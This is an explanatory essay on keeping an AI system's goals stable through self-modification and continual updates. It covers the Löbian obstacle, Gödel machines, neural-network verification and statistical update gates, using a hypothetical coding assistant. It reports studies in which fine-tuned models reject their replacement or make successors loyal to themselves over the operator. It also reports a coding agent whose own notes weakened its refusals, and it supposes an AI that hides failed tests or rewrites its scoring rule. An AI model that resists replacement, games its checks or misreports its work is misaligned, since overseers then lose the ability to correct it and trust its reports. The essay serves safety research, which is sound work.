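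UDT 1.0, the older version, comes closer to this because it chooses one action at a time. For each observation *o*, it picks the action *a* that maximises E[*u* | π*(*o*) = *a*], while remaining uncertain about its other choices. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be green with probability *q*, green is worth $10*q* and red is worth $5(1 − *q*). Below *q* = 1/3 it presses red, even though two green presses would earn twice as much as two red ones. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

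Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. A short proof follows, but it more or less assumes that the agent's decisions are good. Their more informative theorem makes five other assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation and can't trigger further modifications.
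- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as the outwardly identical action would be if the later self were going to make the forced choice anyway.
- The agent expects that leaving the later choice to its decision rule will do at least as well as the best combination of choices it could specify now.
- The later choice that looks best separately is also the best one to combine with a good earlier choice.
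- The agent is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action will result.

Together these imply that a self-modification is worth no more than the best combination of an earlier and a later choice, and that this combination is worth no more than making the earlier choice well and leaving the later one to the decision rule. That is what the agent will do if it doesn't modify itself.

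This agent does reason about a later self whose actions it can't predict. The third assumption is still very strong, since it resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. The proof requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which is hard to guarantee for a system with limited computing power. The restriction on self-modifications also excludes most of what happens to a neural network. One weight update, or one note that CodeBot reads at the start of every session, can change its response to almost any request.

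### Updates that the system can influence

CodeBot doesn't choose the updates that come from user ratings, and Everitt and colleagues don't count such learning as self-modification. They also exclude Q-learning and SARSA, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that change an agent's behaviour as it gains experience. In their framework, the agent follows a single policy that maps its whole history to its next action, and learning is part of that policy. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out user ratings weakening CodeBot's refusals, even if CodeBot would never choose to weaken them.

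The theorems are more relevant to updates that result from the system's own decisions. CodeBot might select which conversations go into its next training set, write notes for later sessions, or start a retraining job on a customer's code. In each case, the current version's action affects how a later version behaves. None of the guarantees carries over, because CodeBot has no explicit utility function and doesn't optimise perfectly, but the theorems' distinctions still help in working out what could go wrong.

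The ignorant agent looks like the most relevant warning for current systems. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the coding agent refused fewer harmful requests after reading its own lessons. It probably didn't intend to become less careful, but wrote down what seemed useful for programming without considering how the text would affect its behaviour elsewhere. A model that deliberately rewrote its own scoring rule to make success easier would be closer to the hedonistic agent and would need a different remedy.

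### Experiments on language models

A property of an AI system is reflectively stable if the system keeps it when given the choice to modify itself. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, ran an early test of this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each model to choose between pairs of cards from the strategy game Dominion, looked for cycles in its preferences and then asked whether it wanted to remove them. GPT-4 had fewer cycles and always chose to remove them, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept them. The models are now old, and preferences between game cards reveal little about goals such as honesty. Still, the experiment showed that a more capable model may be quicker to revise its preferences once it examines them.

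A more direct test uses a constitution, a written statement of the values a model should follow. The experimenter asks a model to revise it, gives the revised text to a fresh copy of the model, and repeats this until the model declines to change it further. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes a close variant using system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each of six models began with an empty prompt. In every round, it drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the change or declared the work finished. Each run used one of three instructions: to do whatever the model liked, to make itself happier, or to make itself better. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in all, each normally limited to 20 rounds.

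Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, mostly within three rounds. Grok-4 stopped in six of nine runs, GPT-5.1 in four, Gemini-3 Pro in two and GPT-4o in one. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds, and it didn't stop. Many of its later revisions were cosmetic. For example, the fiftieth version kept the same eight sections as the forty-ninth and swapped adjectives, though the accompanying note described a remarkable evolution. The Claude models also tested each version in more conversations and discarded about 70% of their drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. Six models are too few to show that more careful testing causes a model to stop.

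The wording of the task also mattered. Grok-4 stopped in every run where it was free to do as it liked or was told to make itself happier, but in none of the three runs where it was told to improve. A developer who tried only one instruction could easily misjudge how stable a model is.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' prompts and survived repeated revision, even in the longest run. This is mildly encouraging for text memory, but Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. Every run started from an empty prompt, so the experiment shows which values the models write for themselves but not whether they would keep a constitution someone else had written.

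*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers gave coding agents different statements of values and measured their performance on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems. When the agents could edit their values in every round, the spread in performance between starting statements shrank to roughly a third. Agents that started with a statement favouring openness did worse than they did with fixed values, while those that started with one favouring conservation did better. The most likely reason is that the agents revised their values towards something similar, although similar scores are only indirect evidence of similar values. If so, CodeBot's developer couldn't rely on a carefully written statement surviving in a file that CodeBot is allowed to edit.

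In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied choices about successors by fine-tuning five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to: the model's weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The training text contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments. Afterwards, the models were more likely to reject a maintainer's proposal to replace whatever they had learned to identify with. Rejections rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. In most cases, the models became more willing to accept changes to the other attributes. A model's inclination to protect its goals may therefore depend partly on how the training text describes the model, even if nobody intended that effect.

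Before this fine-tuning, the original models tended to preserve their preferences and also left the operator in charge, which is roughly the combination that CodeBot's developer wants. In one scenario, the model had to configure a successor, and no backup of the model itself would remain. It passed its own preferences to the successor about 98% of the time, much as Omohundro's argument predicts. In another scenario, the model chose whether its successor should follow the operator, be a continuation of the model, or put the model's instructions ahead of the operator's. It chose to have the successor follow the operator 96% of the time. After fine-tuning, models that had learned to identify with their goal made this choice in only 46% of answers. They made the successor a continuation of themselves in 44% and subordinate to themselves in 10%.

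All of these were hypothetical multiple-choice questions about configuring a successor. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences hardly affected how well the models worked, so what models say they prefer in a successor may be a poor guide to what they would do with real control over a training run. None of these experiments let a model choose an update to its own weights and then measured how the updated version behaved.

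CodeBot's developer could get closer to testing this by giving it a real choice about its notes. Suppose the notes tell CodeBot to report every failed test, and during ordinary work it gets a chance to replace this with an instruction to keep users satisfied. In half the trials, the surrounding text explains that the change would lead later sessions to hide more failures. If CodeBot usually makes the change without the explanation but refuses with it, the problem is probably a lack of foresight, and requiring it to check the effects of each new note might help. If it makes the change in both cases, better foresight won't be enough. A third group of trials should present the same change as a properly authorised decision by the developer. If CodeBot refused this as well, it would be protecting its goals from the people responsible for them.

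After each trial, the developer should start new sessions with the resulting notes and run the specification's tests for refusals, honest reporting and stopping. Because every update changes the weights that determine these choices, the developer would need to repeat the trials on later checkpoints.

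## Requiring a proof before each update

Tests of CodeBot's refusals, or of its choices about its own notes, cover a few thousand situations out of an enormous number. An update gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system, can require more than good results on a sample. The strictest gate accepts a change only if it comes with a mathematical proof that the new version is safe, or at least no worse than the old one. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test.

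### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an agent around such a gate. The machine runs a program *p* with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of *p*, including the proof searcher.

The searcher works from axioms stored inside *p*. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the memory contained at the start, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function *u*, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The starting memory includes *p*, so *p* contains a description of itself. This isn't circular, since a program can print its own text. A rewrite then happens in four steps:

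1. The searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs, and gives more time to those that it rated as more probable at the outset.
2. One of these programs writes down a candidate replacement for *p*, called *switchprog*, and builds a proof about it. The available instructions can only add an axiom, a valid inference or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't enter the proof.
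3. A checking routine looks at the last line. It must be a "target theorem" of the form *u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(don't switch at time *t*₁).
4. If *t*₁ hasn't yet passed, the machine waits for it and hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite almost everything. Nothing else can trigger a rewrite.

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem shows that, if the axioms are consistent, a machine like this won't adopt a small improvement when it would do better to wait for a larger one. If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching and may adopt a better replacement later, and the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of continuing to search. A proof that switching is better than not switching therefore also proves that switching is better than waiting. In a relaxed version, ≥ replaces >, and the machine accepts any change that provably does no harm.

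The machine can even replace *u*, but only if it proves that doing so scores higher under the old *u*. It resembles the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, except that it relies on proof instead of perfect foresight, and it has the same weakness. If CodeBot's *u* were expected user satisfaction, the proof requirement would allow an update that weakened its refusals and provably pleased more users.

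The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, however good. Partly for this reason, later self-improving systems have kept the idea but no longer require proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that practical systems, including several named after the Gödel machine, rely on benchmarks or statistical estimates instead.

The assumption that the axioms are consistent creates another difficulty. Suppose the machine could replace its proof searcher with one twice as fast. Schmidhuber suggests that the benefit may be easy to prove. But a faster search is worth having only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine can establish in advance only that they will be provably good. To value them, it has to infer that what it can prove is true.

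### Löb's theorem

A formal theory *T* consists of axioms and rules of inference. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let □*X* stand for "*T* proves *X*". One might expect *T* to prove □*X* → *X* for every statement *X*, since this says only that *T*'s proofs are reliable. Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove this only for statements that it already proves outright. In symbols, where ⊢ means "proves":

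if *T* ⊢ (□*X* → *X*), then *T* ⊢ *X*.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof line by line. It uses a sentence ψ, "If *T* proves this sentence, then *X*," which is equivalent within *T* to □ψ → *X*. Suppose that *T* proves □*X* → *X*.

1. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → *X*, because the two are equivalent.
2. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because checking a finished proof is a finite calculation.
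3. So if *T* proves ψ, it proves *X*. This argument uses only arithmetic, so *T* can reproduce it, and *T* ⊢ (□ψ → □*X*).
4. Adding the supposition □*X* → *X* gives *T* ⊢ (□ψ → *X*).
5. But □ψ → *X* is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ.
6. By step 2, *T* then proves □ψ, and with step 4 it proves *X*.

If *X* is the statement 0 = 1, then □*X* → *X* means that *T* is consistent. A consistent theory doesn't prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

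### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked what this means for an agent that builds its own successor. Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. It must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

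The agent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe". To conclude from this that *b* is safe, the agent needs □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe). It needs this for every possible *b*, because it doesn't know which actions the successor will take. More generally, to accept whatever the successor proves, it needs □*X* → *X* for every *X*.

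By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves all of these implications also proves every *X*, including "Deleting the customer's database is safe" and 0 = 1. The agent therefore either reasons in an inconsistent theory, which would let it approve anything, or can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, illustrates the problem with a machine *M* that may act once it has verified a certain sentence. *M* builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence. *M* knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but it can't rely on the report. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows how the check will turn out. This is tedious with an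 assistant but impossible with a successor, because the successor's proofs don't exist yet when the agent has to decide.

Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let *M* act whenever it learns that the sentence is provable, and one of his cases matters for continual learning. Suppose *M* can prove that, for each number *n*, *T* proves that the *n*th update will be safe. Even then, no consistent theory of this kind always allows *M* to conclude that all the updates will be safe.

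The counterexample is the statement "*g* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". *T* can prove that every instance of this statement is provable. For any particular number *g*, a finite calculation shows whether it encodes such a proof. If it doesn't, the calculation is a proof of the instance. If it does, *T* is inconsistent and proves everything. If *T* could infer that every instance is true from the fact that every instance is provable, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

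### Weaker successors and other ways round

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with added axioms saying that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. Let *T*₂ be *T*₁ with similar axioms about *T*₁. None of these theories proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the approval.

| Agent | Theory it uses | Successors it can approve |
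|---|---|---|
| A | *T*₂ | Those that rely on *T*₁ or *T*₀ |
| B | *T*₁ | Those that rely on *T*₀ |
| C | *T*₀ | None that rely on any of these theories |

Agent A considers building B, which will take an action only if *T*₁ proves the action safe. A reasons in *T*₂, which has axioms stating that such proofs are reliable, so A can prove that B will be safe. B approves C, which relies on *T*₀, in the same way. C can still act, but it can't approve a successor that also relies on *T*₀, so the chain ends there.

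The agents lose little ordinary mathematics, but they lose one level of trust with each successor. If CodeBot started with 1,000 levels and lost one with every five-hour update, the cycle length that Cursor reports for Composer, it would run out after 5,000 hours, or about seven months. Starting with more levels would only delay this. The arrangement is also backwards for self-improvement, because each agent has to give its more capable successor a weaker logic than its own.

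Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided an explicit countdown with a technique they called parametric polymorphism. The agent's proofs mention a level κ without giving its value, and the agent accepts a successor whose conclusions hold at level κ − 1. Because this rule contains no particular number, the agent and its successor can both follow it, so the design tiles. However, the agent learns only that its successor's conclusions hold one level down, not that they are true without qualification. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

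Unlimited trust would cause a different problem. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It could build a successor to ensure this, and each successor could reason the same way, in which case no one would ever press the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A good solution has to let an agent trust its successors without letting the task be passed on forever.

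Weaver's own solution adds the concept of assertibility. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all of its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. An agent could use this to accept a successor if its rules let it act when "*b* is safe" is assertible. But the system has no general rule for inferring *X* from "*X* is assertible", because such a rule would bring back the contradiction. It also can't assume that every statement either is or isn't assertible. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never labels a false statement of arithmetic assertible. This gives people outside the system good reason to trust it, but the agent can't conclude outright that its successor is safe.

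Ahrenbach found the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. It involves four conditions: the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves, it knows the consequences of what it knows, it knows every theorem of the logic, and it knows that it knows whatever it knows. If the logic also requires that whatever the agent knows is true, or that its beliefs are consistent, a contradiction follows. Ahrenbach avoids the contradiction by removing an axiom. He is reluctant to give up the principle that knowledge implies truth, so the fourth condition, positive introspection, is an obvious candidate.

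Without positive introspection, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. That sounds reasonable for a person, but dropping positive introspection is little help to a gate that uses a proof system. In a theory that includes arithmetic, a finished proof always yields a proof that the first proof exists, so the designer cannot drop the fourth condition.

Switching to probabilistic reasoning, as Demski and colleagues did in their tiling results, doesn't automatically solve these difficulties. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that many of them reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

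### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The obstacle would disappear if the agent could work out every action its successor will take and check each one separately, but it would then already be as capable as the successor. This is the reason for the Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict a mind more intelligent than their own. Researchers call reasoning under this constraint Vingean reflection.

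People already reason about machines without predicting their exact actions. *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would search effectively for winning moves. In the formal research, a proof can likewise include the statement "every action that the successor takes is safe", but it can't depend on a list of those actions.

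*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Existing methods might verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general would invent strategies that nobody had listed. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, defends formal proof as the best model of abstract reasoning then available, but says real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The logical results were therefore meant as a starting point for studying trust, and the fact that CodeBot doesn't reason in arithmetic is only a weak objection to them.

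CodeBot's developer faces the same problem as the agent in the theorems, since nobody can list all the programs that CodeBot will write. Deep Blue's programmers had a reason to believe that the machine was trying to win, because they had written its search procedure and its rules for evaluating positions. CodeBot's developer lacks that kind of reason, having written a training procedure, and knows much less about how the resulting network chooses its answers.

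### What the proof would have to say

Before anyone can prove that an update preserves CodeBot's values, someone has to state this as a mathematical proposition. Refusals seem like the easiest place to start. Let *H* be the set of all requests for malware, and let *z* be CodeBot's weights and notes after the update. The developer would like to prove:

for every *x* in *H*, P(CodeBot complies | *z*, *x*) ≤ 0.02.

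The network computes a definite probability for each possible output, but nobody has an exact definition of *H* or of what counts as complying. The same script may be malware in one conversation and part of an authorised security test in another, and no known formula distinguishes the two cases.

The developer could replace *H* with the 1,000 harmful requests in CodeBot's specification. This would make the set of requests exact, but the proof would cover only requests that the developer can test directly. Alternatively, a second network could classify requests and outputs as harmful or harmless. The proposition would then be exact and cover an enormous number of requests, but it would mean only that CodeBot behaves acceptably according to the classifier. The proof would not cover a new kind of attack that the classifier missed.

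This applies to physical goals as well as moral and social ones. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* discusses an agent whose goal is to produce diamond, which can be defined precisely as an arrangement of atoms. But that definition is usable only if someone can identify atoms in the agent's model of the world. If the agent learned that model from experience, the model's concepts may not match those in the definition.

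A Gödel machine would need to prove even more, because it compares the value of an update with the value of carrying on without it. For CodeBot, this would require axioms about its users. Very little follows from weak axioms. A stronger axiom might be that 90% of the people who claim to be security professionals are telling the truth. If that stops being true next month, the proof will still be valid, but its conclusion will no longer be reliable for the real CodeBot.

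### What verifiers can prove about networks

Some propositions about neural networks are exact, and verification tools can prove a few of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on an annual contest between such tools and describes neural-network verification as an open problem. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical task, a network has recognised a handwritten digit as a 7. The tool must prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, which is more images than anyone could test.

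Many of these tools calculate bounds on each neuron's output. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, *a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. The tool repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has bounds on the final scores. If the lowest possible score for 7 is higher than the highest possible score for every other digit, the property holds.

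The bounds tend to become looser in deeper networks, because simple calculations like this one leave out how the neurons' values depend on one another. The tool can tighten them by splitting the problem into two cases, depending on whether a certain neuron is active. But 30 such splits could produce over a billion cases. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2025, is largely designed to tighten the bounds and rule out cases early.

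The competition's networks are much smaller than current language models. They range from the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with 300 hidden neurons each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. VGG-16 was in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams had voted to include in the main contest. Qwen3-Coder-480B, the coding model in the memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, has nearly 3,500 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

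Computing power is part of the difference. Each tool ran on a single rented machine with at most one graphics processor, and the time limits for a whole benchmark could total at most six hours. A large company could use far more computing power, but the computation needed for splitting into cases can grow exponentially, so a thousand times more power wouldn't necessarily allow a network a thousand times larger.

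The properties are also a poor match for CodeBot's specification. A small change in every pixel usually leaves a picture of a 7 recognisable, so it makes sense to require the same answer. Text has no equally good equivalent of a small pixel change. The competition includes a language benchmark, safenlp, in which small networks classify sentences that another program has converted into lists of numbers. A proof can cover every list near a given sentence's list, but a paraphrase of that sentence may lie outside that region, and a sentence with a different meaning may lie inside it. Adding "I have written permission from the owner" to a request should sometimes change CodeBot's answer, so a proof that small changes never affect the answer would establish the wrong property.

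Even a successful proof applies to only one set of weights. Composer's engineers would need a new proof for each checkpoint, and six hours of verification would take longer than a whole training cycle. Ordinary software has had a similar problem. Lean (2026), a talk on the history of the proof language Lean, reports that when engineers tried to verify whole programs with an automatic solver called Z3, minor edits to the code could break the proofs.

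NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that took part in the competition, includes a statistical method that scales better to large networks and inputs, but Kaulen and colleagues note that it provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### Proofs about the software around the network

Proofs are much better suited to the programs that train, test and install CodeBot, because the developer can describe what they should do in terms of files, records and permissions, all of which have exact definitions. Four properties would be especially useful:

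- **Installation:** no weights go into service unless the test records already contain a pass for exactly that file.
- **Logging:** the system records every update and every new note before it takes effect, and no program can alter earlier entries.
- **Rollback:** the restore command brings back an exact copy of the weights and notes from the tested release.
- **Write permissions:** CodeBot can't change its own tests, their tolerances or the log.

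The first property, for example, is that for every file *w* in service at any time *t*, the records already contained a pass for its digital fingerprint, *h*(*w*), at some earlier time *s*. Unlike "keeps its values", this has no terms that need further interpretation.

Until recently, proofs of this kind were too expensive for most companies. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years of expert work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Such tests can miss a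 rare input that crashes a program, whereas a proof covers every input within its limits. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 test programs built from these libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, and show only that the programs exit normally without a crash or memory error. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor. CodeBot's developer would need a model of its own servers, and would still depend on the hardware matching its model.

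A proof that CodeBot's installer never crashes wouldn't establish any of the four properties above, because a program can install an untested checkpoint and then exit normally. Ruling out crashes and memory errors is still a useful foundation, since attackers often exploit memory errors to get around a program's other rules. The four properties are also fairly simple compared with the behavior of a whole operating system. A carefully designed installer with a proof of the first property seems well within reach in 2026.

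The AI that writes the proofs needn't be trustworthy. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a language model invents and makes the model try again. AI systems can now produce very long proofs this way, such as the 13 million lines in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). CodeBot could write the proofs about its own installer. But people must control the statement being proved, because an AI that could weaken the statement could pass the checker with a valid proof of the weaker version.

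Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, built a small working gate along these lines. The system is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while running. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must supply a Lean proof that it is a "conservative extension", meaning that it may add new behaviour but programs that already worked must give the same results as before. One accepted change made a number followed by other numbers mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate blocked a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists.

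This is close to what CodeBot's developer wants, which is an update that adds knowledge of a new software library without changing the refusals. Amin could prove it because the interpreter's rules are separate and exactly defined, so one rule can change without affecting the others, and a proof can show this. An update to CodeBot's weights, however, may affect every behaviour at once.

Amin's design also shows when the Löbian obstacle matters in practice. Each change comes with its own proof, which a fixed checker examines, so the gate never has to approve all future changes in advance. CodeBot's developer could use a gate like this for the installer without solving the puzzles about self-trust. The difficulty could return if the gate itself can change, as it can in Amin's system, subject to another gate one level up. She lists the logic of repeated changes to the gate as an open question.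 For CodeBot, the simplest answer is to keep the checker fixed and let only people replace it.

Proofs can also protect part of CodeBot's text memory. The developer could prove that no session can delete or alter the line telling CodeBot to report every failed test. But CodeBot could still add a note that contradicts that line, and no proof about the file would show which of the two the network will follow.

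## Accepting updates on statistical evidence

CodeBot's developer can limit the chance of accepting a bad update, even though nobody can prove that an update to CodeBot's weights preserves its refusals. The Statistical Gödel Machine, published in 2025 and since revised, is the closest working successor to Schmidhuber's design. Instead of a proof, it requires test results showing, at a chosen confidence level, that the new version scores higher than the current one. It also limits the chance of wrongly accepting even one update over the whole series.

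### From proposal to confirmation

Each update goes through five steps:

1. A proposer suggests a change. The proposer can be a random search, a training algorithm or another model, because the guarantee doesn't depend on where the change came from.
2. A cheap screening test discards candidates that show no promise.
3. The machine freezes the current version and the candidate, then runs both on the same new test items and records the difference between their scores on each one.
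4. It uses these differences to calculate a lower confidence bound on the true gain, and accepts the candidate only if this bound is above zero.
5. It deducts the cost of the confirmation test from a fixed error budget, whether or not the candidate passed.

Screening and confirmation need separate data because a candidate chosen for its high score usually scored high partly by luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. When the models used 16 items for selection, their final scores overstated their accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

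*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edited itself after practising tasks in various rooms. The researchers first tested the edit with eight random seeds per task, but almost all the variation between tasks was noise. They then planned a new test with 48 fresh seeds per task, and limited the total error rate across all their planned tests to about 0.10. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes, compared with 41.6% for the unchanged one.

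An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the developer fixes the number of test items beforehand. Checking the results every few items and stopping at the first good result would raise the error rate. A statistic called an e-value allows repeated checks. It works as if the developer started with $1 and bet a fifth of the current total on the candidate at each item. The total grows by 20% when the candidate does better and shrinks by 20% when it does worse. If the candidate is no better, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the total reaches $20, which takes at least 17 wins. But with this stake the total tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 55% of the items, so the gate will miss many small gains.

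### A total error of 0.05

Suppose CodeBot's developer tests 100 worthless updates, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. At one update every five hours, 100 updates would take about three weeks.

An error budget divides 0.05 among all the tests instead. One way is to give the *k*th update the share

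α_k = 0.05 × 6/(π²*k*²).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many updates there are. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most 0.05. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes that dividing a budget this way works however the tests depend on one another. This matters for CodeBot because each version descends from the one before.

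The familywise error rate is the chance of making any false acceptance. Many applications instead limit the expected proportion of acceptances that are false, which allows more mistakes as acceptances accumulate. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) explains that the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the familywise error rate, the stricter standard, because it treats an accepted edit as irreversible. CodeBot's developer can restore an old checkpoint, but only after noticing a problem.

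Later updates get smaller shares, so they need more evidence. If each version scores between 0 and 1 on every item, the paired difference lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − α, the true gain is greater than

measured gain − √(2 ln(1/α)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of test items. To certify a measured gain of 0.02, the square root must be no larger than 0.02, so *n* must be at least 5,000 × ln(1/α).

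| Update | Share of the error budget | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 17,500 |
| 10th | 0.00030 | 40,500 |
| 100th | 0.0000030 | 63,500 |
| 1,752nd (one year at five-hour intervals) | 0.0000000099 | 92,200 |

The number of items grows slowly, but the table's counts are too low to reliably accept an update with a true gain of exactly 0.02. Such an update will pass only about half the time, because its measured gain is about as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. The counts can also be higher than needed, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. If the two versions gave different pass-or-fail results on only 5% of items, a normal approximation would reduce the first test to about 440 items and the hundredth to about 2,600.

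If the tests don't grow, the gate will eventually stop accepting anything. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) shows that in a standard statistical model, a schedule like this one makes only a finite number of correct discoveries on average, however long it runs. The designers of the Statistical Gödel Machine prove a similar result for a gate that uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose results per test. In one of their calculations, the tenth candidate tested had a true win rate of 55% but less than a 5% chance of passing its confirmation test, which had at most 512 items. Even the best possible test of that size would have accepted it less than 15% of the time.

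### How well the gates have worked

The first experiments on the Statistical Gödel Machine changed the training settings of small models. On the image-recognition task ImageNet-100, one change passed a screen of four short training runs. In twelve longer confirmation runs, the change reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, and the gate rejected it. In a simple balancing task that the existing agent had nearly mastered, the gate rejected all eight proposals.

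The designers originally reported certified gains as well, including on a simulated spacecraft landing and another image task, CIFAR-10. In their revision, they no longer count these two as certified because the plotted confidence bounds lie below zero. A gate's guarantee holds only if people apply the stated test correctly.

The revision also compares gates in simulated series of 40 proposals, where strong improvements had a gain of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. When every confirmation test had a 5% error limit, 3.95% of the series included at least one worthless acceptance, far below the worst case because the screen removed many poor candidates and the test was conservative. An error budget for the whole series cut this share to 0.15% and lowered the average number of real improvements accepted from 5.4 to 5.0. When the strongest improvements had a gain of only 0.10, the budget lowered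 that average from 1.3 to 0.3.

Nearly all the false acceptances in these simulations had no effect on the score, so the budget mostly prevented mistakes that didn't affect the score. Those mistakes may still matter for goal stability, because an update with no measured benefit still changes CodeBot's weights and so may change behaviours that the test doesn't measure.

Other gates limit errors only within a single round. *PACE* (2026) tests one of these against greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that scores better. Between 33% and 53% of the changes that greedy acceptance kept were false improvements. The gate accepted none of these but did accept the one real improvement. In another experiment with a small Qwen model, greedy acceptance kept about 15 edits, and the model's accuracy on new items drifted below its starting point.

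Hu and Tang, however, found that most proposals after the first were harmful, but that the acceptance rules they tested did no better over whole runs than greedy acceptance. A strict gate also rejects real improvements, so it may not produce a better final score. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports that its own gate, which controls errors across rounds, reached higher final scores than both the Statistical Gödel Machine and PACE. CodeBot's developer might reasonably accept slower improvement in return for fewer regressions, but it can't assume that statistical caution will improve the final score.

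### Test data that the system has influenced

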